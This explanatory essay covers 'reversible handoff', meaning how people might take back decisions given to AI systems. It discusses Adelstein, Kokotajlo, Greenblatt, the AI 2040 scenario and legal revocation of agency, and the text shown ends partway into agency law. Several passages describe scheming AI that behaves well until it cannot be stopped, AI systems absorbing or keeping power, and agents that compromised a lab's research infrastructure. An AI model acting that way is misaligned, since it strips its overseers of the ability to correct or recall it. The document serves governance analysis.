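# Reversible handoff: how people could take back control after giving decisions to AI

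## Handing decisions to AI and taking them back

In a reversible handoff, people let AI systems make important decisions but keep some way to take back control. Researchers who study the arrival of very capable AI use "handoff" to mean giving AI systems decision-making power, a position of trust, or both. For example, a company might let AI run its research, or a government might let AI conduct its diplomacy.

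*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), proposes a legal way for people to take back control. The essay was published in June 2026 for the research organisation Forethought. Adelstein thinks that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided that they are aligned (they really pursue the aims people meant to give them) and willing to revise their values through moral reasoning. He considers the worry that a handoff might fix the AI systems' values permanently. This would be an example of lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard to change for a very long time. As part of his remedy, he says in one sentence that if handoff comes early, there should ideally be "some implementable legal process that would allow humans to retake the reins". He compares this process to a constitutional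 convention, a body called to write or rewrite a constitution, separate from the ordinary government.

The sentence doesn't specify who may start the process, how large a majority it needs, which decisions come back, or what happens to the things the AI systems did in the meantime. Adelstein adds that the prospects look reasonably promising, because AI models already express more concern about lock-in than most people do. That may be a reason to expect caution from them, but it doesn't describe a legal mechanism.

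Adelstein does not even define "early." Before people hand off most critical decisions, he wants strong evidence that the AI systems are not scheming (feigning cooperation while they pursue aims of their own). He also wants them to show philosophical ability, openness to changing their values, stable preferences, enough intelligence for the decisions in question, and a record of good decisions in low-stakes work, such as running a company. By "early" he presumably means before people have checked all of this thoroughly.

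It is also unclear who would vote in the convention that decides whether humans take back control. Adelstein suggests that one of the better ways to hand off decisions would be to give AI systems political rights, after which they would be numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. If they could also vote in the convention, humans could easily lose, but if they couldn't, the convention would strip a large class of citizens of power without hearing them.

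### Trust and decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, divided handoff into two kinds in his March 2026 draft, *Types of Handoff to AIs*. In a trust-handoff, people put AI systems in a position to do grave harm and rely on them not to. In a decision-handoff, people let AI systems make decisions in practice, even if a human formally approves them.

People already hand off both trust and decisions to AI in small ways. Programmers hand off trust when they let a coding model write most of a program and the model could have inserted security holes they would never notice. They also hand off decisions when they accept whatever the model proposes unless it is obviously absurd.

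Kokotajlo's large-scale examples come from *AI 2027*, a work of fiction written as a forecast. By September 2027 in the story, an AI system with superhuman hacking skills has helped build its own company's network security and is designing its successor. If it is disloyal, the whole world may end up under its control. By July 2028, in one branch of the story, a human committee has formal authority over an army of superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than any person. The systems negotiate a complex treaty, and the committee doesn't object. Each time it had objected before, the systems patiently explained why it was wrong, and it agreed.

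Kokotajlo compares this to a child king who trusts a grand vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is law, and nobody has overruled him or needs to. But an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and more or less ignore the king's.

People could hand off decisions to AI without handing off trust, or the reverse. In the first case, AI systems would make all the important decisions under monitoring so good that they still could not seize power, though Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine. He thinks the second case, trust without decisions, is quite likely to last for some time. He expects powerful people to hand off trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop long after that human has stopped adding anything.

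Onni, a reader of the draft, found both concepts hard to pin down. Kokotajlo had written that people might ideally never hand off trust, if some scheme had AI systems watch one another. But he had also listed, as an extreme form of trust-handoff, a world in which diverse AI systems watch one another and people are lost only if all of them collude. This left it unclear whether such a scheme is a trust-handoff or an alternative to one. Onni noted that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and the working class could expropriate the shareholders, but it sounds odd to say that shareholders have handed off trust to workers, because the incentives against destruction are so strong. With a term this loose, someone can defend the weak claim that AI systems could take over if they all coordinated, then move to the strong claim that a very risky handoff is inevitable. Onni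 would rather ask how much oversight there is, how well people have designed the checks, and how far power is concentrated in one AI system instead of spread across several competing ones.

Kokotajlo conceded that he was now somewhat dissatisfied with his terms and asked for better ones. He agreed that it would be nice if they were easier to measure, but denied that they were unfalsifiable. The draft had already said that both kinds of handoff come in degrees, and he treats them as yes-or-no only to make them easier to discuss. He also had a practical reason for keeping the distinction. People whose plans give AI systems dangerous power early can deflect criticism by saying that humans will still make the important decisions, and a separate word for trust makes that reply harder.

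The objection seems stronger against trust than against decisions. Careful observers might disagree for years about whether AI systems could take over, because the question concerns a coalition that has never formed. The vizier test concerns events that people can observe, namely whether anyone objects and whether the objections change what happens.

### Why anyone would hand off

Adelstein expects AI systems to surpass people in virtue, intellect and speed. He argues that evolution was not directed at making people moral, whereas developers can build AI systems with moral aims in mind, so the morality of these systems could be less limited. He also argues that greater intellect would help with problems such as dividing up the resources of space without wasting them in competition, and that some threats may require decisions faster than any human can make them.

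Kokotajlo gives grimmer reasons for handing decisions to AI. If two great powers are racing towards superintelligence and close to war, their leaders may judge that AI systems would handle diplomacy and military strategy better than they can, and may be unable to hand off those decisions without handing off trust too. AI systems could also enforce agreements. The United States and China might each doubt the other's promise to respect its sovereignty, but still trust suitably designed AI systems to uphold that promise.

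In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gives a fuller account of the pressure from rival projects. He uses "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. In a comment on Kokotajlo's draft, Greenblatt equated this with roughly 100 percent decision-handoff, at least for safety work at an AI company.

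Greenblatt argues that as AI systems improve, a developer who refuses to defer to them falls further behind those who do. Past some level of capability, control also fails, meaning the safeguards designed to hold even if the systems were working against their developer. Meanwhile, other dangers keep growing, including a rival's misaligned AI, foreign adversaries and terrorists with new weapons. AI systems no more capable than the best human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people, so they could do far more safety research while a developer holds a short lead over its rivals. If the developer cannot get more time, Greenblatt thinks deferring in a rush would likely be the best strategy left, though he says it carries huge risks and that more time would be much better.

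Greenblatt would defer to systems only slightly above the minimum capability for the job. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. They would also find it harder to seize power, which improves the odds of recovering from a handoff to schemers, though he says this "isn't really a promising hope". His main hope is that the first systems will be aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, with each generation improving on the last. Given a good start and a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, perhaps a month, he tentatively puts the chance that the systems manage the risks at above 90 percent. That estimate excludes scheming, a large part of the problem, which he treats separately.

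A developer could defer to AI on some tasks and keep control of others, and Greenblatt expects this mixed arrangement to matter well before full deference. Even under full deference as he describes it, the AI systems would deal with the emergency and keep options open, while people would keep the slower decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern Earth in the long run and what to do with the resources of space. The systems should also stay corrigible, which means disposed to accept correction, replacement or shutdown by the people entitled to order it. That authority might belong to a particular group or to a structure that humans ultimately run, such as part of the US government.

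Adelstein wants nearly the opposite of what Greenblatt proposes. Above all, he wants AI systems to decide how space is used, because he expects people to get this wrong and to ignore good advice about it. Taking back control under Adelstein's plan would therefore mean replacing a government, while under Greenblatt's it would mean recalling an agent whose authority was limited from the start.

### Handoff by drift

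In both plans, somebody chooses to hand off decisions. The handoff may instead happen gradually, as people leave one more kind of decision to AI systems each month without ever settling the larger question of whether to hand over control. Adelstein himself describes a route in which AI systems would take on more and more decisions because they are better at them, much as each generation takes over from the one before without anyone setting a date. Onni also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt clearly like handing off trust.

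Limited human attention is one cause of drift, and it already shows inside the companies that build AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. These agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, but most of the monitoring is also automatic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one of Anthropic's systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human.

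OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes a smaller example. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. As agents became good at this troubleshooting, attendance fell, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The work moved to agents without a manager having to decide that it should.

As of December 2026, AI laboratories' own figures show that people delegate a great deal of work to AI but few of the largest decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Mint reported in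 September that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

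Drift is hard to reverse by legal means, because revocation ends authority that someone has granted. A committee that approves everything its AI systems propose has granted them no authority, and it formally still holds all its power. On the related question of how to enforce his preconditions in a gradual handoff, Adelstein replies that even a gradual process involves discrete decisions. He thinks AI systems could do much of the economy's work and play a large part in cultural life, but would not rule anyone until people gave them control of the legal system.

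That step would be a natural place to add a clause letting people take back control, but it could come very late. In *AI 2027*, roughly ten months separate Kokotajlo's example of a large trust-handoff from his example of a large decision-handoff, and for part of that time politicians and chief executives still argue and issue orders that the systems obey. If people adopted the clause at the end of such a period, the AI systems it applied to would already be able to ignore it.

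### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is the return of decision-making power from AI systems to people, whoever starts it. Under the vizier test, a reversal is complete for a given class of decisions when an outsider who wants to predict them must once again study what the people involved think and want. Like a handoff, a reversal can cover one field and leave others alone.

Everyday talk of "taking back control" runs together several acts that need separating.

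Stopping a system halts its operation but doesn't necessarily return control to people. On July 20, 2026, after learning that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. People were in charge of the research before and after the shutdown, so no control changed hands. Stopping or restricting one system may also do little to reduce the total amount of machine work. When OpenAI placed further restrictions on one class of models in August, the computing power going to that class fell by 59.2 percent in a week, but growth in other classes made up about 85 percent of the loss.

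Revoking an AI system's authority changes its legal position and perhaps nothing else. People may keep following its advice, just as a king can dismiss his vizier and still ask him what to do. Conversely, people can switch a system off for repairs but leave its authority in force for the next version.

A handoff is reversed only when human decision-making is restored, meaning that people actually decide again. To do so, they need offices to decide from, information that does not all come from the AI systems, and enough skill to use both. Stopping the AI system and revoking its authority may be steps towards this, but stopping it is sometimes unnecessary, since a system that accepts a smaller role can keep working as an assistant.

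Taking back control from AI systems is a separate task from undoing what they did. A reversal changes who makes the next decision, so it can succeed completely without undoing any earlier one. A restored human government might renounce a treaty or repeal a regulation, but it could not bring back an extinct species or people killed in a war.

People may have the right to reverse a handoff without being able to do it. Kokotajlo describes a nonprofit board that hires a scheming chief executive and later finds that it cannot fire them, though it still has the legal right to. Ability can also exist without right, as it would if a company could cut the power to a data centre while a valid contract still entitled the AI system inside to run things for another year. A reversal is credible if it would in fact happen when people used the procedure for it. After a trust-handoff, credibility depends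 partly on the AI systems themselves, since by definition they could do grave harm if they chose to. Adelstein covers this requirement only by asking for an "implementable" process.

It also matters who starts the reversal. In a retaking, people start it, with or without the AI systems' agreement. In a handback, the AI systems do. Adelstein's legal process is for retaking. The essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might hand decisions back, for instance if they concluded that the handoff was a mistake by human standards. A handback doesn't need a convention to start it, but someone has to be able to receive the power, so the essay advises people not to dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

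### Three test cases

Suppose an AI company has let its AI systems choose which research to pursue, and its board now returns that choice to the staff. The board has revoked an authority it had granted, but it has not stopped the systems, which still write code and propose experiments. Whether it has reversed the handoff depends on what the staff do over the following months. If research leads turn down proposals they dislike and the programme changes direction, the handoff has been reversed, and this is a retaking. If they approve the systems' ranked list every week, the handoff continues with an added approval step. In both cases, the models the company trained in the interim still exist, and systems that write most of the code and help guard the network keep their position of trust.

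A government might replace the AI system running its tax administration with another company's system. Officials would have stopped the first system and revoked its authority, but they would not have reversed the handoff, because an AI system would still be making the decisions. Adelstein likens handoff to representative democracy, in which voters hand power to the politicians they elect. Voters who remove a government do not start drafting laws themselves, but they do use a power they kept, which is to choose who governs. The officials would be using the same power if they chose the new system themselves. If they simply accepted the outgoing system's recommendation, they had already handed over that choice too. Being able to replace an AI administrator at will is still a valuable safeguard. But if replacement counted as reversal, a country in which no human had decided a tax question for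 decades could claim to have reversed its handoff every time it changed supplier.

The hardest case is an AI system that returns power after doing things nobody can undo. For example, it might govern for ten years, send self-directing probes to settle other star systems, build a more capable successor, and then hand control to an elected human government. This would be a real reversal for every decision still open, but people would get back less because the probes can't be recalled. On Adelstein's view they would get back far less, since he thinks nearly all the value at stake is in space. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems in charge could limit the damage by pursuing only minimal goals, such as ending the immediate dangers, and leaving space expansion until they understand human values better.

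The successor raises a different problem, because it can keep making decisions. If it obeys the restored government, people have inherited a powerful and possibly dangerous tool. If it obeys nobody and steers events, power has moved from one AI system to another, as it did in the tax office, regardless of what the first system announced. The successor might also be able to steer events but refrain from doing so. People would then be making the decisions again, which would end the decision-handoff. The trust-handoff would continue, because people would now be trusting a more capable system.

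## Whether a way back should be kept

Keeping a way back from a handoff lets people undo a bad handoff in time, but it also lets them undo a good one by mistake. The argument for keeping it has four premises: people may be wrong about the AI systems, the error would show later, a reversal would then work often enough, and the way back would do more good than harm.

An example shows how the premises depend on one another. Suppose a handoff goes well with probability 0.9 and badly with probability 0.1. A good outcome is worth 100, a bad one −500, and a return to human control 0. Without a way back, the handoff is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40. Now suppose people keep a procedure that returns control to them in 60 percent of the bad cases and, by mistake, in 5 percent of the good ones. The reversals in bad cases add 30 and the mistaken ones subtract 4.5, so the handoff is worth 65.5.

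More generally, the way back pays as long as

chance of a bad handoff × share rescued × loss avoided > chance of a good handoff × share wrongly ended × gain given up.

In the example, the left side is 30 and the right side is 90 times the share of good handoffs that people wrongly end. The way back is therefore worth keeping as long as that share is below a third. The figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which premises matter most.

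### Would people be wrong, and would they find out?

Adelstein expects that, fairly soon after advanced AI arrives, people will be able to check whether they have solved alignment. A reader commenting on his essay at Forethought objected that the difficulty lies in verifying alignment "robustly, forever". Permanence matters here because Adelstein wants AI systems to keep revising their values through reflection. A test on the day of the handoff would cover only the values the systems have that day, some of which he hopes they will later change.

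Keeping a way back can still lower the value of a handoff if people are confident enough that it will go well. If the chance of a good handoff rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the handoff is worth 94 without a way back and about 92 with one, because so few bad cases are left to rescue. With the other figures unchanged, the two options break even when that chance is about 0.984. Adelstein proposes that early handoffs should be reversible, and "early" could mean that an honest estimate of the chance of success is still below some such threshold. People would have to make that estimate without relying on the word of the systems they were assessing.

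The second premise is weaker. Adelstein remarks that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. In the second case, the failure would become clear too late for a constitutional convention to reverse the handoff. An AI system that schemes has every reason to behave well until nobody can stop it, so its failure might become apparent only after reversal is impossible. Ordinary incompetence is easier to catch. People will notice if an AI administration ruins the public finances, provided that they still have figures of their own.

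Moral errors are harder to classify. Adelstein expects the best future to look bizarre and alien to people now, but a badly mistaken future would look that way too. On Forethought's podcast, he and the host, Fin Moorhouse, discussed whether people could tell that an AI system was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to judge philosophy beyond one's own level. If they can't, the fact that they find a policy disturbing is little evidence of whether it is a mistake.

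People might also see the warning and do nothing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raises this concern about a proposal to agree in advance on events that would trigger an AI slowdown. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says he would love such a deal if it were credible, but notes that the field has rushed past various things people once considered obvious red lines.

### Would it work often enough, and at what price?

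Another of Forethought's readers asked an AI model to criticise Adelstein's essay and pasted in its response. It included the line "Reversibility is illusory", because no legal mechanism can compel vastly more intelligent systems that control the infrastructure. The claim about compulsion is hard to dispute, but a way back could still work for systems that are mistaken and willing to step down. Such systems may account for a good part of the bad cases.

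If people wrongly reverse 5 percent of good handoffs, the procedure needs to rescue only 9 percent of bad ones to break even. Suppose four in five bad handoffs involve schemers, which people remove 5 percent of the time, and the rest involve honest mistakes, which people correct 90 percent of the time. The overall rescue rate is then 22 percent, and the handoff is worth 46.5 instead of 40. The gain is much smaller than in the original example, and nearly all of it comes from correcting honest mistakes. A way back is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether AI systems are scheming.

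A promise of reversal could even be worse than no promise if people trust it too much and check less. Suppose a government would have waited until its confidence reached 0.9, but goes ahead at 0.8 because it thinks it can change its mind later. Its reversible handoff is worth 36, less than the 40 it would have got from waiting and then handing off permanently. This comparison leaves out the drawbacks of waiting.

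However, the example may exaggerate the damage from wrongful reversals, since it treats each one as final. People who take back power by mistake can hand it over again. If they then end up with 80 instead of 100, the way back would be worth keeping even if people wrongly ended every good handoff once.

Adelstein would probably object to people taking power back by mistake, even if they might hand it over again later. He expects that without a handoff nobody will steer the future by moral values, and he guesses that such a future would have less than 1 percent of the value of the best one. On his view, it therefore matters a great deal whether they ever do hand power over again.

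### Whether human control is just as hard to leave

Some people argue that a handoff to AI is irreversible and therefore requires near-certainty. Adelstein replies that, by the same reasoning, leaving power in human hands is irreversible, so people shouldn't do that either until they are sure. He means this parallel argument to sound wrong, because people can hold power for a while and then pass it to AI systems. But AI systems could also hold power for a while and pass it back, and he sees no obvious reason why that order is riskier. He adds that humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

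The argument does show that human control doesn't automatically keep options open. A dictator with an obedient AI police force might never fall. A religious movement could tell its members' AI assistants to keep them and their children faithful. Some opportunities may also be lost while people deliberate, such as the chance to prevent a wasteful race for the resources of space.

Handing over power and taking it back differ, though, in whose agreement they require. People who hold power can hand it over if the AI systems accept it, but to take it back from far more capable AI systems, people need those systems to agree, or at least not resist. Adelstein could answer that a human government must also agree before it gives up any power. But human governments lose their hold on power more easily, because leaders die, lose elections and quarrel, and their rivals give them reasons to delegate.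 AI systems needn't age, and they could copy their values exactly into their successors.

Adelstein's own forecast is the best evidence for this difference. He thinks it is likely inevitable that humans will eventually stop making most important decisions, because AI systems will be much more capable and selection pressures will favour relying on them. If he is right, human control is very easy to give up, and people may do so without trying. He describes no comparable pressure to return power from AI systems to people.

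While people hold power, they can also study AI systems before relying on them completely. After a handoff, they would learn more by watching the systems govern, but the systems could by then influence what people saw.

The symmetry argument is a good objection to treating human rule as a cautious choice with no downside, but it isn't a reason to drop the way back. If both arrangements can trap people, it makes sense to keep an exit from each. The exit from AI rule has to be built more deliberately, because one is unlikely to appear otherwise. Adelstein himself goes straight from the symmetry argument to his proposal for a legal process.

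### Tied to the mast

Moorhouse and Adelstein also discussed on the Forethought podcast whether to make a handoff reversible or "tie ourselves to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. The idea is that people planning a handoff might similarly foresee that they will later want power back for bad reasons, such as panic or self-interest, and take precautions while they are still thinking clearly.

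The comparison with Odysseus supports a temporary commitment better than a permanent one. He knew exactly which temptation was coming and roughly where it would end, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed. The equivalent would be a handoff that people could not end during a specified emergency, or before a cooling-off period was over. To permanently give up the power to end the handoff, people would need to be confident that every future wish to end it would be a mistake, including a wish based on evidence nobody has seen yet.

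### The amateur and the grandmaster

Adelstein argues against human vetoes with an example from chess. Giving a complete amateur a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would not improve Carlsen's play, because Carlsen is usually right when the two disagree. The amateur would also veto the moves where a veto does the most harm, since a move that only a grandmaster understands tends to look like a blunder to everyone else.

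This is a good argument against letting people overrule individual decisions. A way back is a different power, because it lets people end the arrangement instead of correcting a move. An amateur who can't follow the game can still see that Carlsen has lost ten times in a row, or that he seems to be helping his opponent. In chess, people also agree on the result and assume that Carlsen wants to win. After a handoff, people would be asking whether the AI systems have the same goals as they do.

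Whether the stronger party is "usually right" in a disagreement also depends on how much people initially trusted it. In the worked example, people reverse 60 percent of bad handoffs and 5 percent of good ones. If nine in ten of 1,000 handoffs were going well, people would reverse 60 bad ones and 45 good ones, so most of their reversals would be right. If 99 percent were going well, they would reverse 6 bad ones and about 50 good ones, and Adelstein's chess example would fit much better.

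His stronger version of the objection is that many of the most morally important decisions may be ones that people oppose. His example is the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never considered and which he doubts they would care about even if a superintelligent system told them to. People have already adopted the moral changes they found easy, so the corrections left for AI systems will tend to be the ones people resist. Public pressure would then reverse correct decisions because they were unwelcome.

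If that is so, wrongful reversals won't be spread randomly across good handoffs. Suppose that out of every 100 handoffs, 10 are worth 820 each because the AI systems do something important and unpopular, and 80 are worth only 10 each. These 90 good handoffs are still worth 100 on average. People wrongly end 5 percent of them, as before, but all of these reversals are now among the ten most valuable. The loss rises from 4.5 to 36.9, which is more than the 30 that the rescues save. The way back is no longer worth keeping, even though people make mistakes no more often than before.

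The threat of reversal could also do damage even if no one carried it out. AI systems that expected to lose power for reaching strange-sounding conclusions might stop reaching them. The podcast covered a similar risk, that people might select against moral reasoning with weird results and so lock in something mediocre.

Still, people would probably oppose an AI government's worst errors at least as fiercely as its best insights, and without a way back they couldn't stop either. Adelstein relies on the AI systems' philosophical ability to tell the two apart. If people could verify that ability as thoroughly as he hopes, they would be past the threshold where a way back stops being worth its drawbacks. Until then, the objection is a reason to make reversal slow and deliberate, so that one unpopular decision can't trigger it.

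### When the AI systems are voters

Adelstein's idea of handing off by giving AI systems political rights creates a different problem. He thinks liberal principles support such rights if AI systems are conscious and have interests of their own. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, though he tells readers not to take the number too literally. He argues that with so many digital minds, the only way to prevent handoff would be to disenfranchise them.

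Taking the vote back from AI systems would then be worse than never having given it to them. A tiny minority of humans would be taking rights away from the majority because of what kind of beings they are, even though the majority might have governed well. Few people who believed that the AI systems were moral equals would call this a safeguard.

Adelstein can't easily make this objection, however, because of how he defends handoff against the charge that it disenfranchises humans. He says that democratic participation may be valuable only as a means, that children can't vote and few people object, and that good decisions may matter more than who makes them. If those arguments justify taking decisions away from people when AI systems would decide better, they also justify taking them back when AI systems turn out to decide worse. Someone who thinks voting rights are valuable in themselves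 can object to the reversal, but would have had the same objection to sidelining humans.

Forethought's readers had a more practical worry, that vote counts mean little when someone can manufacture voters. One predicted that powerful actors would quickly multiply digital minds that vote in their interests. Another doubted that humans would notice much difference between rule by a single enlightened AI and life in a "simulated republic" with a 99 percent silicon electorate. A reply pointed out that a single vote counts for almost nothing in any large democracy. That is true, but human voters can still remove a government together, and the humans in the simulated republic couldn't.

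The conflict is much easier to handle before AI systems get political rights than after. People could first settle the terms of reversal and grant political rights only on those terms, so that no AI system would lose a power it had held unconditionally. They could also keep rights that protect AI systems, such as a right against cruel treatment, separate from the power to govern. A reversal would then remove AI systems from office but leave those protections in place. Neither arrangement would satisfy someone who thinks moral equals are always owed an equal vote, because they would consider a way back reserved for humans unjust as soon as the first AI citizen existed.

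### An enforcer that nobody can dismiss

Some people want a handoff because it can't be undone. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote *AI 2027*, published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. They raise the permitted level of AI capability together, then pause in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as able as the best human experts, and spend the following years using those systems to work on alignment.

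Around 2040, once humans are very certain that their AI systems are fully aligned, they give the systems the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. The American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions, but if someone attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI system that controls the missiles refuses.

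Alexander justifies this step by saying that the dangers left by then come from people. Treaties break down. The nuclear arms treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government could also cheat, and he says the plan assumes that China will hide about 1.5 percent of its computing power and train a military AI on it. The plan gives aligned AI systems the final say over such matters so that no human can break a treaty or cheat on one.

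A right of withdrawal would undermine this. Suppose the United States could dismiss the enforcer on a year's notice. China would have to prepare for that year from the day it signed, and the United States, knowing this, would have to prepare as well. Both would keep secret reserves and plans for a renewed race, which the enforcer was meant to make pointless. Similarly, a president who was planning a coup and could switch off the system that refuses illegal orders would do so first.

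*Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* quotes a passage from earlier in the scenario, in which the two governments do keep a way back. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each side's machines are within easy reach of the other's forces. If the deal collapses, each side is expected to destroy its own machines before the other can seize them, so neither can restart the race with the computing power it built up under the treaty. The scenario calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

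Critics of this arrangement have found weaknesses that any way back might share. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* complains that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements short of destroying the machines. In one episode, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell over a risky training method. In a later exchange, the critic adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but detecting dangerous AI progress would depend on a consensus among experts who are notorious for disagreeing. A country that depended less on AI chips than its rival might also trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* warns that deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite sabotage, seizure or hasty destruction during a false alarm.

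One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but still thought transparency plus mutual vulnerability a significant improvement on the present. It may be, but if the only way to reverse a handoff is to wreck both economies, people will hesitate to do it even when they should, and someone with less to lose may do it when it isn't justified.

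### Partial ways back

Letting the parties dismiss the enforcer together but not separately would partly solve the treaty problem. China would have no reason to fear an American withdrawal that needed China's consent. If a defect in the enforcer threatened both countries, both would want it gone. Joint consent fails when the enforcer's errors favour one side, because that side will see no error. It also fails if the same people have seized power in both countries, or if the two leaders agree to dismiss the enforcer so that each can do something terrible at home. The decision would therefore need support from more people than the two leaders.

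Plan A's division between sovereignty and policy is also partial, but in a different way, because people keep control of one layer and give up the other. This would work well as long as everyone agreed which layer a decision belonged to. But a system that refuses to obey a coup has to decide what counts as one. If two people claimed to be president after a disputed election, the system would pick the winner by choosing whose orders to follow, and so the layer people gave up would determine who runs the layer they kept.

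Adelstein suggests dividing control by territory. Humans would have full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, and AI systems would decide how to use the rest of the cosmos. That would protect most of what people now care about, but humans would have no way to regain control of the decisions he considers most important, which are also among the hardest to reverse.

Dividing by time looks more promising. People could keep a broad right of reversal at first, when they know least about the AI systems, and narrow it as evidence builds up. They could also put off decisions that taking back control would not undo. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the risks of going slowly are much smaller once aligned systems have the missiles, and that if the systems need until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence is safe, people should let them have it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher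 who commented on drafts of the scenario, wanted a slower handoff than the one it depicts. Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the scenario's authors would prefer that too.

Time doesn't solve the problem when the AI's job is to enforce a treaty. A treaty most needs firm enforcement at the beginning, when the parties trust each other least and have the least evidence about the AI. In those years they must either give up the power to take back control, and risk having trusted the wrong AI, or keep that power and weaken the guarantee that the treaty will be enforced. Requiring both countries to consent before taking back control seems the best compromise available, though if the AI makes an error that favors one country, that country can refuse consent and leave the other exposed.

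### The case against any handoff

Some people think no handoff of this kind should happen. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that a few huge technology companies are driving a race to automate much of human labour, and that if it goes on much longer, AI itself will win. He wants governments to set limits that nobody may cross, as they have for nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans, and to keep AI a tool. In *Control Inversion* he argues that superintelligent systems would absorb power from their builders instead of granting it to them. If he is right, people who had written a clause for taking power back would be unable to use it.

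Pope Leo XIV objects on different grounds. He has warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He has also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. That seems to rule out both Adelstein's AI electorate and Plan A's sovereignty layer.

The worked example can represent Aguirre's position if the bad outcome is bad enough. With the way back described, a handoff is worth more than human control until the value of the bad outcome falls below about −2,140. Someone who thinks the worst case is human extinction, and values it far below that, should refuse a handoff at 90 percent confidence, reversible or not, but might accept one at much higher confidence. If Aguirre is right about absorbed power, the 60 percent rescue rate is too high. With a rescue rate of zero, a handoff stops being worthwhile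 at −855.

People usually reply that refusing a handoff isn't a stable choice. Adelstein thinks the real question is probably what kind of handoff occurs. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's researchers believe that people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it. They are sympathetic to a complete shutdown of frontier AI development but think that even a well-run one would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within about a decade. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risk from AI, disagrees. He calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects people who work with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers, and he thinks a shutdown has a better chance.

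This dispute is about how long people can hold out, and they can act before settling it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities worldwide, from a decision to halt. People who disagree about whether to halt could still agree to build that ability. The same reasoning supports keeping a way back from a handoff, though it would apply later and under worse conditions, since AI systems would by then be making the decisions.

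Competitive pressure is a weaker answer to the pope's concern about responsibility, because a practice can be unavoidable and still leave nobody answerable for it. On the use of force, this concern conflicts with Plan A less than it seems to. If a launch requires a human order and the AI system can only refuse, people still make every decision to kill, though they can no longer be sure of being able to retaliate. In other areas, a way back would partly meet the concern. Without one, people can be blamed at most for having started an AI government. If they can end it and choose not to, they are also responsible for keeping it, as voters are responsible for a government they re-elect.

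## How law ends delegated power

People already use the law to take power back from agents, trustees, guardians, presidents and international bodies. The methods differ in who has to act, what they have to show, and what happens if nobody acts. Nobody designed these methods for AI systems, which aren't legal persons and which a court today would treat as tools of whoever uses them. But anyone drafting rules for reversing a handoff to AI would probably borrow from them, and some have worked much worse than their drafters expected.

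### Dismissing an agent

In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, a principal can end an agent's authority by telling the agent, without needing a reason or a court order.

A principal can revoke an agent's authority even after promising not to. A company that appoints an agent for five years and changes its mind after one may owe damages for breaking the contract, but the agent can no longer act in its name. The agent can also resign, which would be equivalent to a handback. If neither ends the authority, it lasts for the agreed term, unless circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer want it to act.

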